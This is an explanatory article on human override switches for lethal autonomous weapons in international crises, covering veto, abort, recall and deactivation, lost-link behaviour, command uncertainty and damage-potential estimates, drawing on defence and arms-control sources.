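# Human override switches on lethal autonomous weapons as a tool of crisis management

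## What a human override on an autonomous weapon is

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects warships against missiles and aircraft at close range. It can find a target, classify it as a threat and open fire without anyone pulling a trigger, and it has a control that lets a sailor stop it. That control is a human override, a means for a person to stop or reverse a weapon's action after the weapon has begun to act by itself. In an international crisis, such a control may also matter to presidents and defence ministers who are trying to avoid a war, because they have reason to fear that a single gun will start one.

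The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre Gatling gun that fires at whatever has got past a ship's other defences. It fires 3,000 or 4,500 shots a minute, according to General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024). According to the U.S. Navy's fact file, *MK 15* (2021), it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a target, then assesses whether it has killed it. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, describes the job as one for automated responses faster than human reactions.

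The gun has two main modes. In manual mode it searches for and tracks targets, recommends firing, and waits for the operator. In automatic mode the same computer runs every step from search to kill without waiting for approval. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, explains that a crew would switch to automatic mode because too many threats may be coming in for a person to aim and fire at them all. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, adds that even with a single missile, the seconds spent waiting for a crew member's approval could mean losing the ship. Operators work from a panel near the gun or from another in the combat information centre, the room where the crew follows the radar picture. From there they can make the gun break off from a target in automatic mode, though it fires another 50 or 75 rounds for every second they delay.

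### In, on and out of the loop

In automatic mode, the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon, meaning that once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. This definition follows the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It depends on who picks the target, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is. The Phalanx qualifies even though it dates from the late 1970s, while a modern guided missile with an advanced seeker does not if a pilot chooses the aircraft it is fired at.

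According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), there is no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Much of the debate instead uses the looser vocabulary of the "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting that ends in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine starts attacks and a person can stop them. With a human out of the loop, a person can do neither. An override belongs to the middle arrangement, and Horowitz describes the human on the loop as the one who has an override switch. A weapon can therefore go from "on" to "out" without any change to its software if it loses its radio link.

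The Pentagon counts both the second and third arrangements as autonomous weapons and calls the second "operator-supervised". Its definition of that term requires that operators be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a switch that works too late would not qualify.

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed many studies that graded machines by "levels of autonomy" and concluded that the grading was counter-productive. It focused attention on the computer rather than on the joint work of computer and operator. It also implied that a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission, when in practice the division of labour shifts between phases and between levels of command. The Board was criticising scales of autonomy in general, and Leys applies the criticism to the loop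 categories.

The Phalanx supports the objection. Its crew can turn a switch to change the gun from having a human in the loop to having a human on the loop, so "on the loop" describes a particular attack at a particular moment better than it describes a weapon. The term is still useful in that sense, because the practical question about an override is always who can stop the current attack. The Board's point is stronger when several machines work together. Leys gives the example of software that helps a commander decide where to send aircraft while robotic wingmen fly beside human pilots. People may be able to stop one of those processes but not the other.

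### Four kinds of override

How much harm an override can prevent depends on when someone uses it. Suppose a navy has sent twelve armed drones to patrol around a disputed island, with instructions to attack enemy missile boats.

One of the drones classifies a vessel as a missile boat and signals that it will fire in twenty seconds. The operator looks at the camera picture, sees fishing nets on the deck and forbids the shot. This is a veto, an override that blocks an attack before the weapon fires. It leaves the least trace of any override, because there is no explosion or wreck and the other side may well never notice anything.

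If the operator spots the nets only after the launch, it is too late for a veto. The operator can only abort, which means breaking off an attack already under way, by steering the missile into the sea or blowing it up short of the boat. The fishermen live, but the other side may well have seen the launch. An abort also requires a munition that can receive commands after it is fired, which gun shells cannot. A sailor who stops a Phalanx in the middle of a burst prevents further rounds from being fired but cannot stop those already in the air.

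A recall orders deployed weapons to return or stand down, so it affects the whole mission rather than a single shot. When the two foreign ministers agree to talk, the government calls all twelve drones home, although none of them is attacking anything. On radar, this would look the same as an automatic return to base after a loss of communications, which the Defense Science Board listed in 2012 as a proven but underused capability. But a recalled drone turns back because it has received an order, while a drone that has lost communications follows a lost-link default, which programmers chose before take-off.

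Deactivation switches off a weapon, or a whole class of weapons, until people turn it on again. It can happen before, between or after attacks. After the incident with the fishing boat, for example, the navy suspects the recognition software and shuts down the attack function on every drone of that type, at sea and in port, while engineers look for the fault.

How much an override achieves depends on which part of the system chooses the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that software which fuses sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them should itself count as an autonomous weapon. If the twelve drones get their targets this way, switching one off may only prompt the software to send a neighbouring drone instead, so the override would have to reach the software.

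### Prior approval and preset limits

An operator can stop an attack either by using an override to veto it or by refusing to approve it. The two arrangements differ when the operator doesn't respond because they are busy, asleep or cut off. A weapon with only an override then goes ahead with the attack, while one that needs approval for each attack holds its fire.

The same machine can work either way. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that this puts the human in the loop. A later version of the Phalanx, the Block 1B, lets operators give better-informed approval. According to RTX's *Last line of defense*, they can track and identify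 a target by eye from control stations before the gun engages.

An operator's approval can also become outdated before the weapon strikes. The Pentagon treats a weapon as semi-autonomous, roughly "in the loop", if an operator has chosen a specific group of targets for it, such as one formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a brigade launching a swarm of drones at a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the approval still covers a lone tank in the next valley. An override would at least let someone decide at that point, provided they are watching and still have a communications link to the swarm.

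Limits differ from an override because commanders set them before launch, restricting the weapon to certain hours, a certain area and certain types of target. Under the Pentagon's directive, weapons are expected to finish their attacks within such limits of time and place, and otherwise to break off or get an operator's input. Unlike an override, limits need neither a radio link nor an alert human being. But they fix a judgement at launch, and commanders need an override to act on news that arrives later. The Israeli Harpy is a drone that circles until it detects a certain type of radar and then dives into it. In Horowitz's example, it will destroy the radar whether the radar is on a military base or the roof of a school. And if a ceasefire begins at noon while a weapon's permitted hours run until six, the limits allow six more hours of attacks.

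### Crises and crisis management

A crisis is a confrontation between states in which the risk of war has risen but at least one side still hopes to avoid it. People may already have died, and the border with open war is blurred, but success means something different in each. In open war, sinking an enemy frigate usually helps the side that does it. In a crisis, it may be the worst thing that could happen to that side, because it can start an unplanned war when the two governments might still have settled their quarrel.

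Crisis management is the attempt to end such a confrontation without a war and without giving up what the state cares about most. Governments try to keep their options open, slow events down to allow time to think, control their own forces, and leave the opponent a way out. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, for example, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, which kept the strikes in reserve and gave Moscow days to answer. He assured Moscow publicly that the United States would not invade Cuba and privately that it would remove its own missiles from Turkey, so the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, did not have to retreat with nothing.

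Control of forces went less well. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. Moscow could reprimand the officers and order them not to do it again. If an autonomous weapon were in their place, a government's control over the next shot would depend on limits set beforehand and on whatever override it had.

### Which weapons already attack by themselves

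The clearest cases are defensive weapons that respond to incoming attacks. Kunstmann writes that most large modern warships carry a close-in weapon system built around guns, missiles or both. A land version of the Phalanx shoots at incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

The evidence on weapons that search for targets is thinner and disputed. Just Security counts the Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It also cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a Russian attack drone deployed in February 2025 that reportedly finds, chooses and strikes targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. A 2021 United Nations report raised the possibility that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to their operators. Some analysts interpreted this as full autonomy,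 but the manufacturer rejects that interpretation.

CSIS is more sceptical and says no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the weapon itself, though the V2U comes closest. The paper is not entirely consistent, since it later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Part of the disagreement is over definitions. CSIS means a machine that receives a goal and works out its own route, navigation, target and method of attack, while the Pentagon's definition requires only that the weapon select and engage targets. An old Harpy can meet the Pentagon's definition but fall well short of CSIS's. Most drones on the Ukrainian front still depend on a radio link to a pilot. Software that recognises targets or helps with navigation has become routine there, but CSIS says a single strike by a small piloted drone takes a crew of three to six.

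Overrides are therefore most common on defensive guns with a crew nearby, and rarest on weapons like the V2U, whose appeal is that they keep working when operators lose contact with them.

There is no publicly known crisis whose outcome depended on whether someone could switch off an autonomous weapon. Horowitz remarked in 2016 that convincing evidence about such weapons was hard to gather because they mostly did not exist yet. In 2018, Leys acknowledged the lack of historical data and instead worked through five imagined crises, drawing on research about crises and about the weapons. Newer drones have since been used in combat, but in an open war, where neither side is holding back in the hope of avoiding one. The available evidence is indirect: accidents with older automated weapons, wargames, survey experiments and scenarios like those of Leys. The accidents are real events, but most happened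 in wartime. Wargame players know that nobody will die, survey respondents risk no forces of their own, and scenarios include only the surprises their authors thought of.

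## Why leaders want to be able to stop their own weapons

A government that sends autonomous weapons into a crisis cannot be sure what they will do, may struggle to find out afterwards why they did it, and may lose the means of giving them new orders. These three problems make up command uncertainty. An override helps most with the first, because a leader who can stop a weapon has less to fear from a surprise. It does little to explain an attack that has already happened, and it does not work on a weapon that cannot receive the stop order.

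### What the weapon will do

Engineers can write a weapon's rules for recognising targets by hand, or they can train software on examples, such as thousands of labelled pictures of ships. Trained software tends to work well on inputs that resemble its examples. On other inputs, its performance "degrades unpredictably and without warning", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). The software gives wrong answers with the same confidence as right ones, and the group doubts that operators will reliably notice in time. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Rajan and Badman, 2025) also counts poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of such weapons. The twelve drones around the disputed island, for example, might have learned to recognise missile boats from pictures taken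 in calm, open water. In a storm, they could classify a trawler with a large crane as a missile boat and report near-certainty.

Crises are likely to produce unfamiliar conditions because they are rare and no two are alike. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) makes a similar point about software for detecting nuclear missile launches. There are too few real nuclear attacks to train it on, so engineers would have to use simulated ones. A navy faces much the same problem when it prepares its drones for a standoff that has never happened.

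Opponents may also deliberately mislead the software. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, imagines a militant group putting a targeting radar on a school so that an Israeli Harpy fires the first shot. Even when nobody deceives it, the software may correctly identify a type of weapon but not which version it is. Michael Carl Haas, a Swiss-based security researcher, gives the example of China's DF-21 missile in The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The missile has nuclear, conventional and anti-ship versions, and the same organisation operates all of them. A drone hunting for the anti-ship version could destroy nuclear missiles instead, and Beijing might conclude that an attack on its nuclear deterrent had begun.

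Horowitz objects that much of this literature assumes careless armed forces. Militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly, and the difficulty of testing AI has slowed the American military's adoption of it. Tired, angry or badly trained people also make deadly mistakes. Both points are fair, but testers can only try the conditions they think of, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) warns that governments which believe they are in a race will cut corners on testing. Unlike a tired sailor's mistake, a software error may also recur in every drone running the same program, so leaders have a reason to want the power to deactivate a whole class of weapons as well as veto single shots.

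### When two sides' weapons react to each other

An autonomous weapon's behavior is harder to predict when another country's autonomous weapons are nearby. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe a severe crisis in which both sides have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. The software has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed. A glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame, a sudden turn by the other swarm or a simple malfunction could set off an exchange of fire. Although each side can test its own swarm beforehand, it cannot test how the two will interact, because no government will share the software with its rival.

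Altmann and Sauer support this with cases from commerce, where programs written by competitors already react to each other. In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using software to price the same out-of-print textbook about flies. *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that one program set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, while the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first one's. Together, these harmless-looking rules raised both prices by roughly 27 per cent with each full round of adjustments, because the two multipliers have a product of about 1.268. At that rate a $100 book passes $23 million after some fifty rounds, and the textbook did reach $23.6 million. The prices would have fallen if the product had been less than one, but neither seller could calculate it without knowing the other's rule.

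Rival swarms could escalate a conflict even if neither government programmed its weapons to start a war. If one side's software responds to each attack with somewhat more force than it received, and the other side's responds with almost as much as it received, the exchange will grow.

Altmann and Sauer's more important example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes and computerised high-frequency trading played an essential part. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) puts the loss at a trillion dollars over about 36 minutes. Circuit breakers, rules that automatically suspend trading when prices move too fast, prevented a further fall.

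The comparison holds for the factors that affect prediction: secret programs, competing owners, and reactions too fast for people to follow. In other respects, weapons are worse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that the market quickly recovered, but no one can reverse deaths. A stock exchange can also halt every trader at once, because all of them have accepted its rules. Altmann and Sauer note that no such authority stands above states, and CNAS (2018) likewise observes that battlefields lack circuit breakers. An override stops only one side's weapons, so a government that uses it during fighting may leave its own swarm defenceless against the other side's.

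There are also reasons to think a military spiral would be slower and smaller than a financial one. A trade takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, whereas a drone has to fly within range and carries only a few munitions. Two swarms would therefore soon run out of munitions unless the clash drew in other forces or led leaders to believe a war had begun. Altmann and Sauer say their mechanism requires autonomous weapons on both sides, and Leys wrote in 2020 that no such clash was known to have occurred. The market cases show that interacting programs can do what none of their owners wanted, but not how often weapons would do so.

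These cases also suggest that a person could stop only the slower spirals. The textbook's price climbed for weeks until one of the sellers stepped in, whereas only automatic rules were quick enough in the flash crash. A hand-operated override suits a slow exchange, in which drones shadow each other for days and occasionally fire a shot. For an exchange that lasts seconds, governments would need to program limits beforehand.

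### Why it did what it did

Suppose one of the twelve drones sinks a coastguard vessel, and the rival's foreign minister calls to ask whether the government ordered it. If a gunner had fired, investigators could ask him why. But a trained program consists largely of numbers that engineers did not choose one by one, and investigators cannot learn why it fired by reading them.

Leys illustrates the difficulty with AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind trained to play the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and it beat an earlier version that had learned from expert human games by 100 games to none, using strategies that experts described as previously unknown. Militaries that want the best performance may therefore end up with weapons whose behaviour their own soldiers cannot interpret. Leys assumes that performance and comprehensibility trade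 off to some degree, and one board game is weak evidence for that. However, a government in a crisis may have only an hour to interpret a weapon's behaviour, whereas Go experts could study the recorded games at leisure.

To check compliance with an arms control treaty, Altmann and Sauer propose "glass boxes" that securely store a weapon's sensor data and every exchange with its operators. The same records could show within hours whether anyone had ordered the attack on the coastguard vessel, though not necessarily why the software classified the vessel as a missile boat.

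A government that finds out why its weapon acted as it did still has to persuade its opponent. Horowitz notes that it is difficult to signal that something was an accident when software is involved, and that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a weapon is. Altmann and Sauer write that the difference from a remotely controlled drone may be little more than a checkbox on a screen. Haas argues in The National Interest that the weapon's software becomes, in effect, an additional actor in the crisis, which the opponent may fear regardless of what the government intends. He concedes that one could have said the same of Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force of the Cold War, which sometimes acted without effective political supervision. The problem is therefore older than the software, but Moscow could ask its officers in Cuba why they had shot down the spy plane, and a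 government cannot question software in the same way.

An override lets a leader hold back the other eleven drones until engineers find the missing explanation, which the override itself cannot supply. But this assumes that the trouble started with the weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which the United States and China fight a limited nuclear exchange and no one is completely sure what caused it. In their story, neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons and the leaders give the orders themselves, so an override switch on the weapons would have been of little use to them.

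### Whether orders still reach it

Autonomous weapons are attractive because they can work without a radio link, but leaders cannot call back a weapon that is operating without one. An enemy can jam or hijack a link, and the link always adds some delay between an order and its execution. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, adds that the link's signals may reveal the weapon's location.

How much control a government loses depends on where it sends the weapon. Haas considers autonomous aircraft over friendly or undefended territory as easy to recall as crewed ones, and easier than ballistic missiles. But they are most valuable deep inside defended airspace, where jamming is heavy and constant transmissions would reveal their position. They might be out of contact there, at least intermittently, for twelve hours or more. If two governments agreed on a ceasefire in that time, the aircraft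 could go on attacking.

Submarine crews have long worked under such conditions, and one crew came close to disaster on 27 October 1962, the same day Soviet officers shot down the spy plane over Cuba. According to Leys, the Soviet submarine B-59 had been unable to reach its commanders for two days when American warships dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. The crew believed the Americans were trying to kill them. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes, which the crew had permission to use without asking Moscow. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent, which under Soviet rules was enough to prevent a launch.

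When no order could get through, the last check on B-59 was a person on board. An autonomous weapon in that position would have had only its lost-link default and its preset limits, which programmers and commanders would have chosen without knowing about the depth charges. But the officers were exhausted, frightened and working in 45-degree Celsius heat, and they might have fired for those reasons. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine could wait before shooting back because it feels no fear and has no instinct to save itself. But programmers would have to program the machine to wait, and a navy that expects to lose its drones if they wait has little reason to ask for that.

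### Speed and the loss of control

In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz focuses on two characteristics of autonomous weapons: they may operate faster, and they may leave people with less control over battlefield choices. He adds that governments are very uncertain about what such weapons will be able to do, partly because their programming is opaque.

Leaders may want to deploy lethal autonomous weapons for their speed but be deterred by the reduced control over them. A force that reacts faster may win. But speed can also bring a quicker defeat, as Horowitz warned in remarks reported in NTI's *Risky Business*, and fear of such a defeat may push leaders to act early. Sisson, in *Multistakeholder Perspectives on the Potential Benefits, Risks, and Governance Options*, a summary of a workshop at the United Nations, similarly describes leaders who fear the consequences of delay and have less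 time for caution. Reduced control is a drawback from the start. In his 2026 article, Horowitz argues that leaders dislike limiting their own choices about escalation, and that militaries like to keep full control of their weapons, especially those that can cause mass destruction.

Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in March 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except where events move faster than humans can react, as in cyber warfare. He immediately added that the United States might have to reconsider if a rival was more willing to delegate. The same competitive pressure affects decisions about overrides.

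If leaders hesitate to deploy autonomous weapons because they fear losing control of them, an override should make them more willing. That helps a navy that wants the drones on patrol, but the effect on the crisis is uncertain. A government with a reliable switch may send weapons to the disputed island that it would otherwise have kept in port, and more weapons near the island mean more chances for a mistaken shot. If a government sent the drones only because it wrongly believed the switch was reliable, the switch would be worse than none.

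Leaders' doubts also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to how well the weapons work. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, too little after disappointments, and about the right amount once they have experience with it. He cites survey research in which soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when the two had identical capabilities. He thinks the danger is greatest when a military is enthusiastic enough to deploy software that still has serious faults. Leaders at that stage would feel less command uncertainty than they should, and might see an override as an unnecessary expense. Horowitz calls his model notional and built it for nuclear forces, so it is only a plausible guess about drones.

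### Always and never

Nuclear planners have long faced a similar conflict between readiness and control, which they call the always/never problem. Nuclear weapons should always launch when leaders order it, and never without proper authorisation. Measures that help with one demand tend to hurt the other. A government that fears losing its capital in the first minutes of a war can let local commanders fire on their own authority, but then more people can start a nuclear war. It can instead fit every warhead with a lock that needs a code from the capital, but then the warheads are useless if the capital is destroyed before it sends the code.

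Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that handing authority to lower-level commanders early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses a recognised red line. States whose communications are easy to destroy are the most tempted to do this, and Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, fears that they will take risky steps to protect their arsenals.

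Activating an autonomous weapon is a small, non-nuclear version of this delegation. A Carnegie Endowment chapter on nuclear and cyber war describes leaders who authorise military action in advance "without knowing exactly when and how it will be used". A defence minister who activates twelve drones does the same. An override helps with the "never" half of the problem because it lets the minister take the authority back.

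An override switch guards against an unwanted attack less securely than a lock on a warhead, which works even when nobody responds. The switch also makes drones less certain to fire when the navy needs them to, because the channel that carries a stop order may fail, or an enemy may use it, at that moment.

Cold War false alarms are the best evidence that people can stop weapons from firing in error. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. According to Altmann and Sauer, the causes of Cold War false alarms ranged from sunlight reflected off clouds to training tapes loaded by mistake, and people held back in every case they mention.

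These cases support human approval before a launch more directly than they support an override. Doing nothing was the safe choice for Petrov and the others, because the weapons they faced would stay in their silos unless someone acted. Someone supervising an autonomous weapon has to act to prevent the attack. The officers also had longer to think. Ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, while the operators of the American Patriot air-defence batteries that mistook allied aircraft for enemy targets in 2003 had seconds.

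### Leaders who prefer less human control

Some governments have reasons to accept less human control. Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to automate its nuclear forces depends on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident state can accept slow procedures with people at every step. One that expects to lose its missiles or its leaders at the outset may accept a machine that sometimes makes mistakes, because otherwise it may not be able to retaliate at all. He suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be relatively more tempted to automate.

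The Soviet Perimeter system reflected this reasoning. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the General Staff and check for a response. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

On this description, Perimeter could launch unless commanders held it back, like an autonomous weapon with an override. It could therefore still launch if they had been killed. A state that fears a first strike thus has a reason not to require approval for each launch, but much less reason to reject an override. Its main worry about an override would be that an enemy might send a false stop order.

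Russia is a difficult case for Horowitz's argument linking insecurity to automation, because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals and might be expected to feel secure. Yet it has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's perceived inferiority in conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. The United States, by contrast, declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear use. Horowitz treats the link between insecurity and automation as a hypothesis to be tested in the coming years. The link is even less certain for conventional drones, although a state that expects to lose its command posts on the first day of a war has a similar reason to want weapons that can keep fighting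 without them.

Authoritarian rulers may have a different motive, because they often distrust their own armed forces and promote officers for loyalty over competence to prevent coups. Horowitz expects them to be sceptical of autonomous weapons at first, because they dislike delegating power at all. But a squadron of fighter aircraft needs pilots, who could attack the ruler, while a few loyalists in a central command post could run a large robotic force. For such a ruler, automating nuclear forces would also reduce the risk that an officer like Arkhipov refuses to launch.

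However, many of these regimes maintain several rival armed forces so that none becomes strong enough to seize power. A single robotic force under one command post would remove that protection, because whoever controlled the post could take over the country.

A ruler who distrusts his officers need not give up the override. He may want it only in his own office, because an officer aboard a ship could use it to disobey him. A stop order would then have to pass through every link between the capital and the drone, and no one closer to the drone could send it in his place.

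## How a stop order reaches a weapon, and how it fails

For a stop order to work, someone must notice that the weapon is doing something wrong, and someone with the authority to stop it must decide to do so. The order must then reach the weapon over a communications link, with proof that it is genuine, such as a code. Finally, the weapon must carry out the order and enter a safe state. Each step takes time, during which the weapon may keep attacking, and the order fails if any step fails.

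### From the first mistake to a safe state

Suppose one of the twelve drones around the disputed island mistakes fishing boats for missile boats and starts sinking them. If the operator's screen shows only the software's labels, it will list destroyed missile boats, and the patrol will seem to be going well. Even an attentive operator may not learn of the mistake until the fishermen radio for help.

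*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to show how long such confusion can last. A repair tag hid the indicator light for a closed valve, and the light for a second valve, which was stuck open, failed. Facing some 2,000 alarms, the operators took eight minutes to discover the first problem and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the second. Some of what they did in the meantime was wrong. A drone's operator, like a reactor's, sees the machine only through its instruments.

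The person who notices the mistake may not have the authority to stop the weapon. If only the defence minister can recall the drones, the operator has to reach the minister and explain the problem while the drones are still firing. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) proposed a rule that would avoid this problem for nuclear missiles. Under this rule, leaders who delegate the authority to launch a missile must also delegate the authority to destroy it to the same level of command. Applied to the drones, the rule would let any captain with the authority to activate them stop them too.

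The drone must then distinguish its own side's order from an enemy's imitation. A lax check may accept a false order, and a very strict one may reject a real order, for example because the navy changed its codes while the drone was on patrol.

A drone that accepts a stop order still needs a safe way to carry it out. A ground robot can switch off, but a drone over a town has to hold its fire and keep flying, and any missile it has already released needs a separate command. The drone should also confirm that it has stopped attacking, or its commanders won't know whether to warn ships in the area. A weapon that ignores commands, which Scharre compares to a mad guard dog, can disrupt operations across a wide area without attacking anything, because nobody dares go near it.

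### How many attacks come before the stop

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the amount of harm a malfunctioning weapon could do before a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long the correction takes. If we ignore the size of each attack and assume that the weapon doesn't run out of ammunition, the rest reduces to a simple estimate:

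wrong attacks before the stop = attack rate × stop time

Stop time runs from the weapon's first wrong act to the moment the order takes effect. The figures in the following examples are invented.

A drone attacks a fishing boat every 10 seconds. The operator takes 20 seconds to notice and 10 to decide, and the order takes another 10 to reach the drone and take effect. The stop time is 40 seconds, so the drone makes four attacks. If a minister had to decide and took ten minutes, the formula would give more than 60 attacks. But a drone with six missiles would fire them all within the first minute, so the minister's order would come too late to prevent any attacks.

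A submersible has orders to sink enemy warships and meets one every 5 days. It loses contact on the day a ceasefire begins and remains out of contact for 15 days. It sinks one ship on the first day and two more before contact returns. A faster operator could have halved the number of attacks in the first example but would make no difference here, because nearly all of the delay comes from the loss of contact.

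A ship-defence gun mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile and finishes its engagement in four seconds, but the crew need six seconds to recognise the mistake and press the switch. If the gun engages something once a minute, the formula gives a tenth of an attack. The formula doesn't count the first attack, which has already happened, so the real number is at least one. The switch can stop only the next engagement, so the crew would have needed to veto the attack before the gun fired to save the aircraft.

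The number also grows with every weapon that shares the fault. If all twelve drones misclassified fishing boats and attacked at the same rate, they would make 48 attacks in 40 seconds. For this reason, Scharre warns that autonomous weapons might fail less often than human-controlled ones and still do catastrophic damage.

He illustrates the effect of time and ammunition by imagining the same targeting fault in several weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong one. The Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours. It can destroy only one wrong target, but its operators may be unable to recall it or any others they have already launched. A hypothetical autonomous drone could search for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it had fired all its missiles.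 If a person had to approve each shot, they could stop the drone after its first mistake.

This comparison is based on reasoning about designs rather than accident records. It does not depend on how often the targeting fails, because it covers only how much worse the same failure becomes when a weapon has more time and ammunition and nobody can correct it.

### Why the link breaks

The most obvious way to cut a weapon off is jamming, in which a strong enough signal on the same frequencies drowns out the order. An enemy may also damage the satellites, relay stations and cables that carry radio orders. Leys expects a capable opponent to attack these early in a war. In one of his scenarios, the United States sends stealthy submersibles into the South China Sea with orders to sink any Chinese navy ship they meet. The two sides then destroy much of each other's satellite communications. When a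 ceasefire comes two weeks later, the United States cannot call off the submersibles until it restores its satellites, and before it can, one of the submersibles sinks a cruiser.

Under water, the link is weak even without enemy interference. Ordinary radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so a submersible usually has to bring an antenna to the surface to receive a detailed message, which makes it easier to find. A navy that wants it to stay hidden will accept long periods of silence, so a stop order must wait for the next contact.

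Leys notes that a large swarm of weapons communicating all at once may overwhelm both the radio channels and the people receiving the messages. One remedy is to let the weapons plan their own routes, so that they need fewer messages. CODE, an American research programme, went further and aimed for a swarm with a single operator nearby, or with no direct operator at all.

A crowded channel probably interferes more with noticing a problem than with sending a stop order. Dozens of video feeds need a lot of capacity, but a stop order can be tiny. The code Frankel proposed for destroying a missile was only 32 binary digits long. A navy might therefore still be able to stop the whole swarm but lack the video it would need to know that it should.

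Militaries may deliberately cut a weapon off from radio so that nobody can hack it by radio, but this also prevents it from receiving their own orders. Leys discusses the extreme case of a swarm designed to be unable to communicate with its commanders. He compares it to the Japanese soldiers who kept fighting long after the Second World War ended, although a swarm could do far more damage.

### What a weapon does without a link

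When no order can get through, the weapon follows its lost-link default. Programmers can set this default to return, loiter, shut down or carry on, and each is a poor choice in some circumstances.

Returning to base takes a drone out of the crisis, which makes it the natural choice for a peacetime patrol. But an enemy could then clear the island of drones by jamming them. The drone also has to find its way home, and if it relies on satellite navigation, the enemy may be jamming that too.

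Loitering keeps the drone nearby so that commanders can resume the patrol or call it home once the link is back. Nuclear bombers once waited in a similar way under a system called Positive Control. President Eisenhower approved it in 1958, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Bombers could take off on warning of an attack and circle at "failsafe" points until they received an order to attack or return. Unlike a drone, they had crews aboard who could deal with the unexpected. A drone that circles without contact uses up fuel and is an easy target for the enemy. To the other side, it also looks like an armed aircraft that is staying on purpose.

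Shutting down ends the attacks fastest. It suits a robotic sentry on the ground, although it leaves the sentry's post undefended. An aircraft that shuts down crashes, and a boat drifts until someone, possibly the opponent, recovers it.

A weapon that carries on when jammed keeps its military value, but this is the only one of the four defaults that lets the attack continue. In the submersible example, it caused all three sinkings, and no improvement to the switch would have prevented them.

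Programmers must also choose how long the weapon waits before it treats the link as lost. Links drop out often, and a drone that flew home after two seconds without a signal would rarely finish a patrol. But if its attack function stays on while it waits, the wait adds to the stop time. With a five-minute wait, the drone that attacks every 10 seconds could make 30 attacks before its default began, if it had enough ammunition. Switching off the attack function at once and waiting five minutes before flying home would prevent this, but the drone could not attack during any interruption, however short.

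### Limits that need no link

Preset limits still apply when a stop order can't reach the weapon. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) say the core problem is that the surroundings, rather than the user, trigger an autonomous weapon. They recommend combining preset limits with fail-safe mechanisms, control of the surroundings and supervision by people who can step in.

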